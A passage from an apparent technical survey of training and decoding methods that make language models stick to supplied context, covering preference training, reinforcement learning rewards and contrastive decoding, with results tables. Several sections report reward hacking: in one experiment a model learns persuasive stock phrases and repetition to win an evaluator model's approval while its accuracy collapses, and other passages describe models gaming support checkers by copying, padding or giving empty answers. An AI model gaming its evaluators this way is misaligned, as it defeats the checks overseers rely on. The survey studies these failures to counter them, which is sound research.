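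On BBC articles, the 13B model gained slightly more faithfulness than the 7B model and lost less overlap with the journalists' summaries, so a larger gain in faithfulness doesn't have to come with a larger loss in overlap. Within one model, however, a higher $\beta$ reduces faithfulness and increases overlap. In a separate test on BBC articles, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered AlignScore from 65.37 to 59.30 and raised ROUGE-L from 30.66 to 33.80.

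Results on tables were more mixed. SCOPE raised the 7B model's entailment score on all four datasets, but it lowered the 13B model's score on restaurant descriptions from 93.39 to 91.61.

Five people also compared descriptions from SCOPE and ordinary fine-tuning for 125 ToTTo tables, with each person reading 25. They judged SCOPE's description more faithful for 50 tables (40.0%), the ordinary one for 19 (15.2%), and the two equal for 56 (44.8%). SCOPE's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the annotators had to record a tie whenever both descriptions contained an error, so the ties include an unknown number of cases where SCOPE still failed. No two people read the same table, so their agreement can't be measured. The test also left out summaries, where the gains in AlignScore and the losses in overlap were both largest.

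### Faithful text or human text

In most of these experiments, a person wrote the preferred output and two models wrote the rejected one. The model being trained could therefore lower the loss by making machine-sounding text less likely, without checking outputs against the context.

The low-noise result is the best evidence against this explanation. At $\alpha = 0$, the rejected sample is the fine-tuned model's normal output, so the pair contrasts human and machine writing with few added errors. If that contrast were enough, training with low noise should have worked well, but it damaged the model.

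After training, the models' summaries of BBC articles also overlapped less with the journalists' summaries, and Duong and colleagues observed that the trained models tend to quote the article directly. The journalists often added facts, so a model that had learned to imitate them would probably have become less faithful.

Duong and colleagues also applied SCOPE to Alpaca, a set of instructions whose answers were written by an OpenAI model rather than by people. AlignScore on BBC articles rose from 84.70 to 86.59, and the entailment score on ToTTo rose from 35.89 to 37.81. These gains are smaller than those from task-specific training, so human style could account for part of the larger gains. The gains with Alpaca could also be smaller because few of its instructions come with a context.

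The model might still learn a different shortcut, which is to avoid abrupt turns in general. Mixing two models produces such turns, as when a governor becomes "the first woman elected". A good control would use the fine-tuned model's own supported outputs as the preferred ones, so that the two outputs in each pair differ only in whether the models were mixed.

### Documents that contradict what the model knows

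In *Context-DPO* (2024), Baolong Bi and colleagues built preference pairs in which the preferred answer follows a document and the rejected answer follows the model's conflicting stored knowledge. The pairs come from ConFiQA, the collection of false documents also used to test *ParamMute*. In one part of ConFiQA, each question is about a single false fact. In another, each question requires several steps of reasoning with one false fact among them, and in the hardest part every step is false.

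Other researchers have since retested the method. In *REFO*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3-8B gave the document's answer to 33.7% of the hardest questions before training and 71.7% after it. The method trains on ConFiQA, so its scores on other datasets are more informative. On NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in a real document with a different name, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.8%. On SQuAD, where the passages are unaltered, it rose from 88.2% to 89.9%.

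*Context-DPO* acknowledges that its tests focus on conflicts and that the method needs more validation on ordinary retrieval tasks. The small gain on SQuAD suggests that the method at least does no harm on such tasks. However, its training pairs cover a narrower range of errors than SCOPE's. They teach the model which of two incompatible answers to choose, but not to avoid unsupported additions such as "amoxicillin".

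### Answers that quote more

A model that copies its answer from the document has little opportunity to add anything. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared six models' answers to 839 RAGTruth questions and found that the models that copied more had fewer unsupported words. Six models are too few to establish that copying is the cause, so the researchers tested the idea by training models to copy.

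Coverage and density both measure how much an answer copies from the document. Coverage is the share of the answer's tokens that lie in copied fragments. Density is the sum of the fragments' squared lengths divided by the length of the answer, which gives long fragments more weight. If a ten-token answer contains copied fragments of five and three tokens, its coverage is 0.8 and its density is 3.4. A single copied fragment of eight tokens gives the same coverage but a density of 6.4.

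For each question, a large model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote six answers. Three came from ordinary prompts, including one that asks for citations. The other three came from prompts that require heavy copying:

- One selects relevant sentences from the document and puts them in order.
- One does the same and adds short linking phrases.
- One has a "writer" revise an answer until a "reviewer" finds that it copies enough.

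Long and colleagues filtered the responses for support, copying, relevance and fluency, then had a judge model rank those that passed. The best copying response became the preferred one. If the dataset supplied a correct answer, they appended it to the preferred response and appended wrong answers to the other copying responses. This produced about five pairs per question for DPO.

Quoting does not guarantee faithfulness, because true sentences can form a false account if the phrases between them are wrong. With the linking prompt, answers from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.0 on two support checkers, compared with 70.7 for an ordinary prompt. But the judge model, which checked for distorted facts and invented causal links, rated the linking-prompt answers well below the ordinary ones. The same happened with two of the other three models.

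The main test was FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions about passages that contradict established facts. The trained Llama-3-8B chose the passage's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for *Context-DPO* and 67.1% for an ordinary prompt that tells the model to rely on the passage. Long and colleagues emphasise that they used only 365 training questions, against 18,000 for *Context-DPO*, but 241 of the 365 came from FaithEval. Although they removed these from the test, their model had still been trained on the same kind of question, unlike the competing methods.

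ConFiQA is a fairer test because none of the 365 questions came from it. On its hardest part, the model's accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 37.3% for the prompt and 92.1% for *Context-DPO*, which was trained on ConFiQA. This is strong evidence that the training carries over to new conflicts.

It is less clear that quoting is responsible. When Long and colleagues left out the appended answers, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. In FaithEval, the appended correct answer is the one that the false passage supports, so these pairs teach the model to choose the document's answer over others, much as Context-DPO does. Quoting does seem to help, since the full method beat a version trained only on responses from the three ordinary prompts. The gain on FaithEval is also much smaller when measured by whether the model's written reasoning contains the exact correct answer. By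 that measure, the trained model scored 37.2%, the prompt 34.2% and Context-DPO 36.7%. Exact matches are rare because FaithEval's answers are long, so this measure may miss some real improvement.

After training, the model's median coverage was 0.84, compared with 0.55 for the prompt, and its median answer was 126 tokens long instead of 199. The benefit was largest when the document contained something worth quoting. On questions about medical abstracts, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.9% when experts had readily agreed on the answer, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% when they had at first disagreed. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, became slightly less accurate on the questions they had disagreed about.

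### The same model with and without its retrieval heads

*From Interpretability to Performance* (January 2026) applies DPO to the pairs described earlier, in which an intact model writes the preferred response and its masked version writes the rejected one. Because both responses are machine-written, differences between human and machine writing cannot explain the results. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking removes 40 attention heads. The training set has about 294,000 pairs based on real chat requests. These requests average only 64 tokens, and most do not include a document.

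The aim was to improve performance on long inputs in general, not faithfulness specifically. The test, HELMET, averages scores across seven kinds of task. The table shows Llama-3.1's results on 128,000-token inputs after DPO with different kinds of rejected response.

| Source of rejected responses | Average | Answers with citations | Ranking passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.40 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 27.81 |
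| Smaller model | 47.53 | 4.22 | 13.44 | 33.12 |
| Same model, chosen by a judge | 46.05 | 3.72 | 12.47 | 30.48 |
| Same model, other heads masked | 47.19 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 34.62 |
| Same model, retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 33.45 |

Masking heads other than retrieval heads gave about a third of the total gain, so some of the benefit comes from preferring an intact model's outputs to a damaged one's. Summaries improved at least as much with this control, but citing and ranking passages improved mainly when retrieval heads were masked. Citation is the task closest to faithfulness, and its score rose by 70% but remained very low.

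Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered the average to 37.34. The model had written those responses itself, so it could learn nothing new from them, and the useful information must have come from the contrast with the rejected ones. The gain shrank from 2.28 points to 0.49 when training used about 10,000 pairs instead of 294,000.

After training, the 40 heads that had been masked copied more than before. Their retrieval scores rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads, even though DPO adjusts all of the model's weights and does not target those heads. This suggests that the rejected responses lacked what the heads normally supply, and that strengthening the heads was the easiest way to favour the responses generated without masking.

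Other models gained less. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 44.73 to 45.62, and training with randomly masked heads did about as well. This model's ability to copy is spread over more heads, so the unmasked heads can partly compensate for the masked ones, and the two responses differ less. In both Olmo-3 models, masking retrieval heads also beat masking other heads at every input length. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

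### Pairs that improve with the model

All the methods so far create their pairs once, before DPO begins. As the model improves, it stops making many of the errors in those pairs. Wang and colleagues' REFO creates new pairs during training. It runs for five rounds, each with 1,000 search questions and a document for each.

The model first answers every question twice, once with the document and once without, and the answer with the document is preferred. After DPO on these pairs, the updated model answers with the document again, and its new answer is preferred over the previous model's answer to the same prompt. This second step can be repeated once more if the model's faithfulness score is still rising.

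The newer answer isn't always better, so a support checker scores both, and REFO keeps a pair only if the preferred answer scores higher by a set margin. For pairs with one answer written with the document and one without, this margin rises from 0.2 to 0.4 over the rounds. The two steps produce pairs of different difficulty. An answer written without the document may be very different from the good one, like SCOPE's noisier samples, whereas answers from two successive models are likely to be similar. When Wang and colleagues left out the second step, Llama and Mistral learned more slowly and stopped improving at a lower level.

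They also tested a version of DPO that uses attention. For each preferred answer, they compute a lookback ratio,

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{written}}},$$

where $A_{\text{context}}$ is the average attention on a token of the context and $A_{\text{written}}$ is the average attention on a token of the answer so far. They average this ratio over all heads, layers and steps, and divide it by the average for the whole dataset to get $r$. The loss becomes

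$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r^{k}\,(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big),$$

with $k = 3$ for Llama and Mistral and $k = 7$ for Qwen. If a preferred answer has a lookback ratio 10% above average, its effective $\beta$ is 1.33 times as large with $k = 3$, and 1.95 times as large with $k = 7$.

The paper describes $r^k$ as a scaling factor for each pair. If so, the loss does not directly reward attending to the context. Early in training, it gives more weight to pairs whose preferred answer already drew heavily on the document. The gradients from those pairs also shrink sooner, as they do with any larger $\beta$.

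The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model's output contained the document's answer. The ConFiQA columns cover its hardest part.

| Method | NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap, Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Swap, Mistral-7B | ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B | ConFiQA, Qwen2.5-7B | ConFiQA, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 73.5 | 79.4 | 67.8 | 33.7 | 40.2 | 27.8 |
| SCOPE | 76.7 | 79.8 | 49.6 | 63.8 | 31.0 | 26.7 |
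| Context-DPO | 82.8 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 71.7 | 47.0 | 51.5 |
| REFO | 90.1 | 84.8 | 87.8 | 74.0 | 43.2 | 69.8 |
| REFO with attention weights | 88.2 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 74.1 | 50.4 | 73.3 |

REFO beats Context-DPO in five of the six columns, even though Context-DPO was trained on ConFiQA. The attention weights helped Qwen most and made little difference to Llama. With Mistral, they improved results on ConFiQA but worsened them on MemoTrap, which tests whether a model will end a well-known phrase in an unexpected way when told to. Mistral scored 34.3% on MemoTrap before training, 54.8% after REFO and 42.7% after REFO with the weights. The weights' more consistent benefit was faster improvement in the early rounds.

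SCOPE may have done poorly here because Duong and colleagues designed it to train a separate model for each task, while Wang and colleagues trained once with it on their search questions and then tested on everything. SCOPE also cut Llama's score for following layered instructions from 2.75 to 0.16, whereas the score with REFO was 2.81. In Duong and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca, though, SCOPE matched ordinary fine-tuning on general tests. SCOPE most likely suits a specialised model and is a poor choice for training a general assistant on a narrow set of questions.

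The scoring in this table gives full credit to any output that contains the document's answer, whatever else it contains. If the document said only "antibiotics", "antibiotics, specifically amoxicillin" would count as correct. The gains therefore show that REFO makes models rely on the document when it conflicts with their memory, but not how often the trained models still add unsupported details. REFO's support checker, which decides which pairs to keep, penalises such additions when it detects them. Removing the checker slowed learning in Llama and Qwen. Mistral did poorly with the checker, and Wang and colleagues suggest that their margins were too strict for Mistral's weaker answers and left too few pairs to learn from.

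## Reinforcement learning that rewards supported answers and justified refusals

Apart from REFO, the preference methods in the previous section trained on a fixed set of good and bad outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new outputs throughout training. It answers each question several times, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The score can also reward the model for declining when the context lacks the answer, which none of the earlier methods were designed to teach.

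### How GRPO compares a group of answers

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same question and context, gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and computes the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the context is a patient's record that lists only "Antibiotics", and the model is asked which antibiotic the patient received. The model should decline, so a refusal earns +1 and any drug name earns −1. In an invented group where one in four responses is a refusal, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87.

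| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | −1 | −0.58 |
| Amoxicillin | −1 | −0.58 |
| Azithromycin | −1 | −0.58 |
| The record does not name the drug | +1 | +1.73 |

Training raises the probability of every token in the fourth answer and lowers it for the tokens in the other three, in proportion to the advantages. GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and usually adds a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

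If all four answers had named a drug, every reward would equal the mean and the group would provide no training signal. A model that declines such questions 1% of the time produces at least one refusal in only about 8% of groups of eight, so learning to decline is slow at first.

### CANOE scores a long answer through a short one

GRPO needs a reward that a computer can calculate for every answer. This is easy if the answer is a name and hard if it is a paragraph. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, use short answers to score long ones. Their method, CANOE, starts with facts from the database Wikidata, such as Super Mario's country of origin being Japan. GPT-4o writes a passage and a question for each fact or chain of facts, so the right answer is known in advance. The 10,000 training examples cover four tasks:

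- In 2,000 examples, the passage states the answer directly.
- In 2,000, the model has to combine a chain of up to four facts.
- In 1,000, the context mixes passages written for up to three different questions, and the model has to find the relevant one.
- In 5,000, which are built like the other three kinds, a similar but false answer replaces the true one, so answering from memory fails.

The model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It earns one point if the short answer exactly matches the known one, one if the long answer passes a test, and one if the output uses the right format. In the test, the model answers the question again with its own long answer in place of the passage. The long answer passes if the model now gives the right short answer.

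This second reward depends only on whether the long answer conveys the right fact. "Super Mario comes from Japan" earns it, even if an invented release date follows. With a true passage, the model might even answer "Japan" from memory after a useless long answer. The false passages make this much less likely, which may be one reason they help. When Si and colleagues replaced them with true ones, the share of long outputs that MiniCheck classified as having no unsupported statement fell from 74.6% to 69.7%.

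Some reward for long answers was essential. With ordinary GRPO on the same questions, the model learned to give a short phrase whatever the task. When asked to summarize an article, it wrote "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o gave this model's long outputs an average quality rating of 23.5, compared with 64.3 for the untrained model and 79.7 for CANOE.

The table compares CANOE with its starting model and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from August 2024 and o1 from December 2024. For questions, it gives the percentage of outputs that contain the expected answer, and for the last three tests, the percentage with no unsupported statement. The table covers 11 datasets, and one row averages four of them.

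| Test | Llama-3-8B | With CANOE | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, false documents | 58.2 | 80.9 | 42.7 | 57.9 |
| CNQ, false documents | 45.2 | 73.4 | 55.9 | 39.1 |
| FaithEval, false documents | 52.0 | 74.6 | 47.5 | 52.0 |
| FiQA, true documents | 59.3 | 84.9 | 79.6 | 89.7 |
| Four sets with retrieved documents | 44.8 | 51.7 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| Summaries of BBC articles | 64.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 | 81.0 |
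| Simplified text | 77.1 | 84.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Long answers (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 | 64.9 | 70.3 | 68.0 |
| Average of the rows | 57.4 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 66.6 |

Si and colleagues emphasise that a small model outperforms GPT-4o and o1 on average. Most of its lead comes from the three tests with false documents, and documents of this kind make up half of its training data. ConFiQA and FiQA also use the same 41 kinds of fact as the training questions. Both OpenAI models, which are now about two years old, did better than the small model with retrieved documents and on all three long-text tasks.

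The improvement over Llama-3-8B itself is more impressive, since long-text scores rose 6 to 10 points even though the training set contained no summaries or simplifications. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples gave an average score of 56.4, slightly below the original model's, so the data alone does not explain the gain.

### Teaching a model when to decline

Every question in CANOE's training set has an answer in its context, so training never rewards the model for declining to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains on questions with and without enough context. In one example, the original passage says that compulsory schooling began in Massachusetts in 1852, and the altered version leaves out the state and the year. The rewards are as follows.

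| Response | Context is sufficient | Context is insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| Declines | −1 | +1 |

An answer of "1852" to the altered passage loses a point even though it is true, because the model must have remembered or guessed it. In this respect, the reward matches the definition of faithfulness. When the context is sufficient, however, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a refusal. In a group with two wrong answers and two refusals, the wrong answers have an advantage of +1, so training makes them more likely. Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward of −1 for wrong answers and found that the training data had broadly the same effects.

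They report two such effects. The first appears when the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different datasets. Some of their questions require several Wikipedia passages and others only one. The table shows, in percent, how often Llama-3.1-8B answered without enough context (over-answering) or declined despite having enough (over-abstention).

| Training data | Several passages: over-answering | Several passages: over-abstention | One passage: over-answering | One passage: over-abstention |
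|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Answerable questions with several passages, unanswerable with one | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Answerable questions with one passage, unanswerable with several | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Each question with both kinds of context | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

In the second and third rows, the model mostly learned to recognize the source. It could earn nearly every reward by answering one kind of question and declining the other, without checking whether the context was sufficient. Training on both versions of each question removes this shortcut. The damage varied between models. Qwen3-4B improved on both kinds of question even with the third row's data, although training on both versions still worked best.

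Matched versions may still leave a subtler shortcut. A language model rewrote the single passages to remove the answer but left the originals unchanged, so the trained model could learn to detect rewriting. The test passages were made the same way, so they would not reveal this. The multi-passage questions are better evidence because the researchers replaced one passage with an irrelevant one instead of rewriting it. A useful control would be to have a model edit the original passages too, without removing the answer.

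The second effect comes from the proportion of answerable examples. The table gives results on single-passage questions. "Both right" is the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly with enough context and declined to answer without it.

| Answerable share | Llama-3.1-8B over-answering | Llama-3.1-8B over-abstention | Llama-3.1-8B both right | Qwen3-4B over-answering | Qwen3-4B over-abstention | Qwen3-4B both right |
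|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 9.6 | 15.0 | 65.1 | 7.7 | 21.5 | 55.4 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 10.5 | 73.4 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 63.4 |
| 75% | 34.5 | 3.0 | 59.7 | 33.9 | 3.8 | 57.4 |
| 100% | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 23.9 |

The rewards help to explain the pattern. Let $q$ be the probability that the context is sufficient, and $a$ the probability that the model's answer is correct if it is. Answering earns $qa - (1-q)$ on average and declining earns $(1-q) - q$, so answering pays when

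$$q > \frac{2}{3+a}.$$

With $a = 0.8$, the threshold is 53%. If the model cannot tell whether a passage is sufficient, its best estimate of $q$ is the share of answerable examples in training. It should therefore decline when that share is 25% and answer when it is 75%. (This ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each group counts.)

An even mix gave the best "both right" score for both models, but this score weighs the two kinds of context equally. A search tool that finds the answer 90% of the time might justify a higher share of answerable examples, and a medical application might need a lower one. Changing the rewards also moves the threshold. If the penalty for an unsupported answer is 3 points instead of 1, the threshold at $a = 0.8$ rises from 53% to 69%.

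### FaithRL and rewards for reasoning steps

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates its rewards from the model's performance before training instead of setting them by hand. Let $x_0$ be the share of questions the model handles correctly, including justified refusals, and $y_0$ the share it gets wrong by giving an answer. A correct response then receives $+y_0$, an unnecessary refusal 0, and a wrong answer $-x_0$. On an answerable question, answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing if the chance of being right exceeds $x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. This threshold is higher for more reliable models. On MuSiQue, the training dataset, it is 62% for Llama-3.1-8B and 78% for Qwen2.5-7B, which initially gave fewer wrong answers.

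FaithRL also scores the reasoning. A verifier model checks whether each step uses the passages that the dataset lists as necessary for the question. If a response has a positive advantage, training reinforces only the steps that pass, and if the advantage is negative, it penalises only the steps that fail. Training therefore does not reinforce invented steps that happen to precede a correct answer, or penalise good steps that end in a wrong one.

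The table shows average results on three sets of questions that require several documents, some with a necessary document missing.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B correct | Llama-3.1-8B wrong answers | Qwen2.5-7B correct | Qwen2.5-7B wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Gui and colleagues call the wrong answers hallucinations, including those that misread the documents, but they don't count a correct answer from memory to an answerable question as one. Their main measure combines the two rates into one score, which they prove FaithRL's outcome reward maximises. FaithRL's lead on this score is therefore partly a result of its training objective, so the separate rates are more informative.

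For Qwen, the new outcome rewards alone cut wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, but correct responses also fell, from 82.8% to 79.8%. Adding the step checks recovered most of that loss. The share of supported reasoning steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, though some rise was to be expected because training rewarded those steps directly. Ordinary GRPO hardly changed the share. The main practical obstacle is that someone has to identify the necessary evidence for every training question.

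Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, use the name FaithRL for a different method, which needs no list of evidence. A support checker scores each sentence of the reasoning against the whole context. When it finds an unsupported sentence, the model also writes a new continuation from the text before that sentence, so training can compare it with the original.

Their experiments show that rewarding only the final answer can reduce faithfulness. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained this way with GRPO, accuracy barely changed, from 69.3 to 69.9, but the share of final answers that a judge model found faithful fell from 90.1% to 81.8%. With the step rewards, accuracy was 73.7 and the faithful share was 91.5%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GRPO made the final answers more faithful but the reasoning less faithful. *GRACE* (2026) also found that rewarding only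 the task score lowered the faithfulness of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning, from 67.7 to 63.6, and that adding a reward for faithful steps improved both measures. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

### A model's yes-or-no verdict as the reward

If there is no known answer, another option is to ask a model whether the output is good. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ask an evaluator model a yes-or-no question and use the logarithm of its probability of "Yes" as the reward. A probability of 90% gives −0.1, 50% gives −0.7 and 1% gives −4.6, so a confident "No" brings a large penalty. The evaluator can be a separate model or the one in training. On school mathematics, training with the question "Is the answer correct?" raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the true answers.

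For faithfulness, they asked an evaluator whether the context supports the answer, even if the answer seems false. They combined a reward based on its verdicts with one for matching the known answer, and trained on 1,600 examples from eight reading datasets. On 300 FaithEval questions with false passages, the base model scored 28.2%, training on known answers alone gave 61.8%, and the combination gave 70.4%. Most of the improvement came from answer matching. The verdicts probably added something, although a difference of 8.6 points on 300 questions is only about twice its standard error. Adding the verdicts also lowered average accuracy on the reading datasets from 62.1% to 57.0%. About two thirds of that loss came from DROP, a dataset that often requires arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. Perhaps the evaluator rejected calculated answers because the passage does not state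 them.

Longer training carries a greater risk. In the mathematics experiment, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to use phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and to repeat its final answer many times, which made the evaluator more likely to agree. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse, because the trained model found phrases that worked on most of them.

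Showing the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the questions prevented the decline, and showing it for 1% left only a slight one. A developer could try the same with a small set of examples in which people have checked whether the context supports the answer. But 1% may not be enough for faithfulness, because that result comes from mathematics and the faithfulness experiment used known answers throughout.

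### Passing the support checker without being useful

A support checker gives full marks to several kinds of useless answer. The model can copy out the patient's entire record, state only that he is 45, or repeat five times that he has pneumonia. Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable to this because training makes such an answer more common whenever it scores above the group's average. The penalty for moving away from the starting model helps to a limited extent, but *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites work showing that this penalty fails when the reward is occasionally wrong by a very large amount.

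Support scores favour short outputs, most strongly when the reward requires every statement to be supported. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported, an output with ten statements earns that reward only about 60% of the time. Rewarding the fraction of supported statements is less harsh, but the model can still raise its score by writing only what it is surest of. On factual questions, rewarding correct answers or penalizing unnecessary refusals counters this. A summary has no single correct answer, so training on summaries needs a reward for covering the source's main points. CANOE's second reward does this for only one point, the answer to the question.

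Copying is harder to discourage because it is sometimes right. A quotation may be the best answer to a medical question, and the Copy-Paste method in the previous section trains models to copy. But a summary made of copied sentences may condense very little. CANOE's second reward would give the maximum score to a long answer that repeats the whole passage. Si and colleagues tried adding a reward based on length to prevent such answers, but it made no significant difference to their results. *Copying Is Not Grounding* compares individual sentences instead of whole answers. It reinforces only supported sentences in the model's own words, never copied or empty ones.

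In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the reward for supported steps led the model to pad its reasoning with true sentences that added nothing. To counter this, they compared each sentence with the most similar earlier one. A near-duplicate loses 0.2 of its one-point reward the first time the model returns to that earlier sentence, 0.4 the second time, and so on, until the fifth repeat earns nothing. However, sentences in a chain where each rephrases the one just before would lose only 0.2 apiece. A second penalty, for repeated sequences of words, mattered more. Removing it lowered the DeepSeek model's faithfulness by 5.7 points and its accuracy by 7.6, while removing the first penalty lowered them by 1.9 and 1.2.

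Similarity penalties don't catch padding that is true, new and irrelevant, such as a remark about the patient's age in an answer about his treatment. FaithRL (Gui et al.) can catch it, because a step passes only if it uses evidence that the question requires. But none of these reward terms corrects the checker's mistakes. If the checker accepts "amoxicillin" because the drug is a plausible treatment for pneumonia, training will reinforce that answer. Some of the reward should therefore come from examples with known labels, and a different checker should score the finished model.

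## Contrasting faithful and unfaithful predictions while the model writes

Contrastive decoding changes how the model chooses each token but, unlike the methods in the last three sections, leaves its weights alone. A developer can therefore use it instead of training or add it to a trained model. At every step the model makes two predictions, an ordinary one and a deliberately worse one, and the method favours tokens that score higher in the ordinary prediction than in the worse one.

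### The decoding rule

Write $z^+(v)$ for the logit of token $v$ in the better prediction and $z^-(v)$ for its logit in the worse one. The model chooses its next token from the combined logits

$$z(v) = (1+\alpha)\,z^+(v) - \alpha\,z^-(v),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast and $\alpha = 0$ is ordinary decoding. Suppose the model is about to name the patient's treatment, and the worse prediction comes from a version that relies on stored knowledge. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and invented logits, the calculation is as follows.

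| Token | Better logit | Worse logit | Combined logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| antibiotics | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 × 3.0 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 3.40 |
| amoxicillin | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 × 2.8 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.66 |

The gap between the tokens grows from 0.2 to 0.74, and the share of "antibiotics" rises from 55% to 68%.

The rule raises a token relative to a rival whenever the better prediction favours it by more than the worse one does, whether or not the context supports that token. If the worse prediction had also favoured "antibiotics", with logits of 3.5 and 1.0, the gap would have been −0.26 and the correct word's share would have fallen to 44%.

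Strong contrast can also favor nonsensical tokens. With $\alpha = 1$, a token with a logit of −6 in the better prediction and −20 in the worse one gets a combined logit of 8, while "antibiotics" gets 5. Some methods therefore consider only tokens that already have a high probability in the better prediction.

### Taking the context away

The simplest way to get a worse prediction for contrast is to run the same model without the context. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) calls subtracting this prediction context-aware decoding. In its example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model answers "Two" because its training data is older. Without the document, the model gives "Two" an even higher probability, so subtracting that prediction makes the right answer more likely.

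The experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$ for summaries and $\alpha = 1$ for documents that contradict stored knowledge. On NQ-Swap, the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early 2023 model without instruction tuning, rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. On summaries of BBC articles, its score on FactKB, an automatic measure of consistency with the source, rose from 47.7 to 66.4. When the documents were unaltered, LLaMA-30B's accuracy also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, but that of FLAN-T5 XXL, which had seen questions from this dataset in training, fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. The rule would be expected to cause this drop, because the "worse" prediction is often right when a model can answer without the document.

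*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) measured this damage on six newer models with up to 14 billion parameters. With context-aware decoding, the models got wrong 7.1% of the questions that they had answered correctly from true passages with ordinary decoding. In one case, the passage gave 1960 and 1980 as the years when the US hockey team won Olympic gold. Llama-3.1-8B answered "1960" with ordinary decoding and "not provided" with context-aware decoding. The model had presumably learned the year in training, so the passage added little to that token's probability, and the contrast favored a different answer.

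Removing the passage also changes the instruction, because a prompt without a passage can't tell the model to use one. Lee and colleagues separated the two changes by generating the worse predictions from two different prompts. One keeps the instruction but substitutes a passage from another question. The other keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and answer from its own knowledge. Substituting the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's answers by a median of 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. Reversing the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted what the model had memorized, so it is the safer contrast to apply strongly. Their method uses both, with a strength of 1.0 for the instruction and 0.5 for the passage. The table gives the change from ordinary sampling in points, averaged over the six models.

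| Source of the worse prediction | False passages | True passages |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone (context-aware decoding) | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| Passage from another question | +5.8 | −0.3 |
| Opposite instruction | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Both of these, with separate strengths | +7.2 | +0.8 |

The combined method still made 3.7% of previously correct answers wrong. A stricter prompt needs less computation but helped less. Telling the models to follow the passage even when it contradicted what they had learned in training raised the NQ-Swap score from 56.9 to 60.3, and adding the contrast to that prompt raised it to 66.8.

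All these tests use short or multiple-choice answers, so they provide little evidence about unsupported additions. Removing the context has a further weakness for such additions, because a context raises the probability of what it suggests as well as what it states. Suppose the output is only "He is given". With the record, the logits are again 3.0 for "antibiotics" and 2.8 for "amoxicillin". Without it, nothing indicates pneumonia, and the logits might be 0 and −2 because "antibiotics" is the more common word. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the combined logits are 3.60 and 3.76, so the contrast now favours the unsupported drug. The problem should shrink once the output mentions pneumonia, since the model can then guess the drug without the record too.

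### Disturbing the attention heads

A second approach keeps the context in both predictions but damages the model's ability to read it. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, masked the retrieval heads that the needle test identifies. Their main version sets the strength at each step to the entropy of the ordinary prediction,

$$\alpha_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

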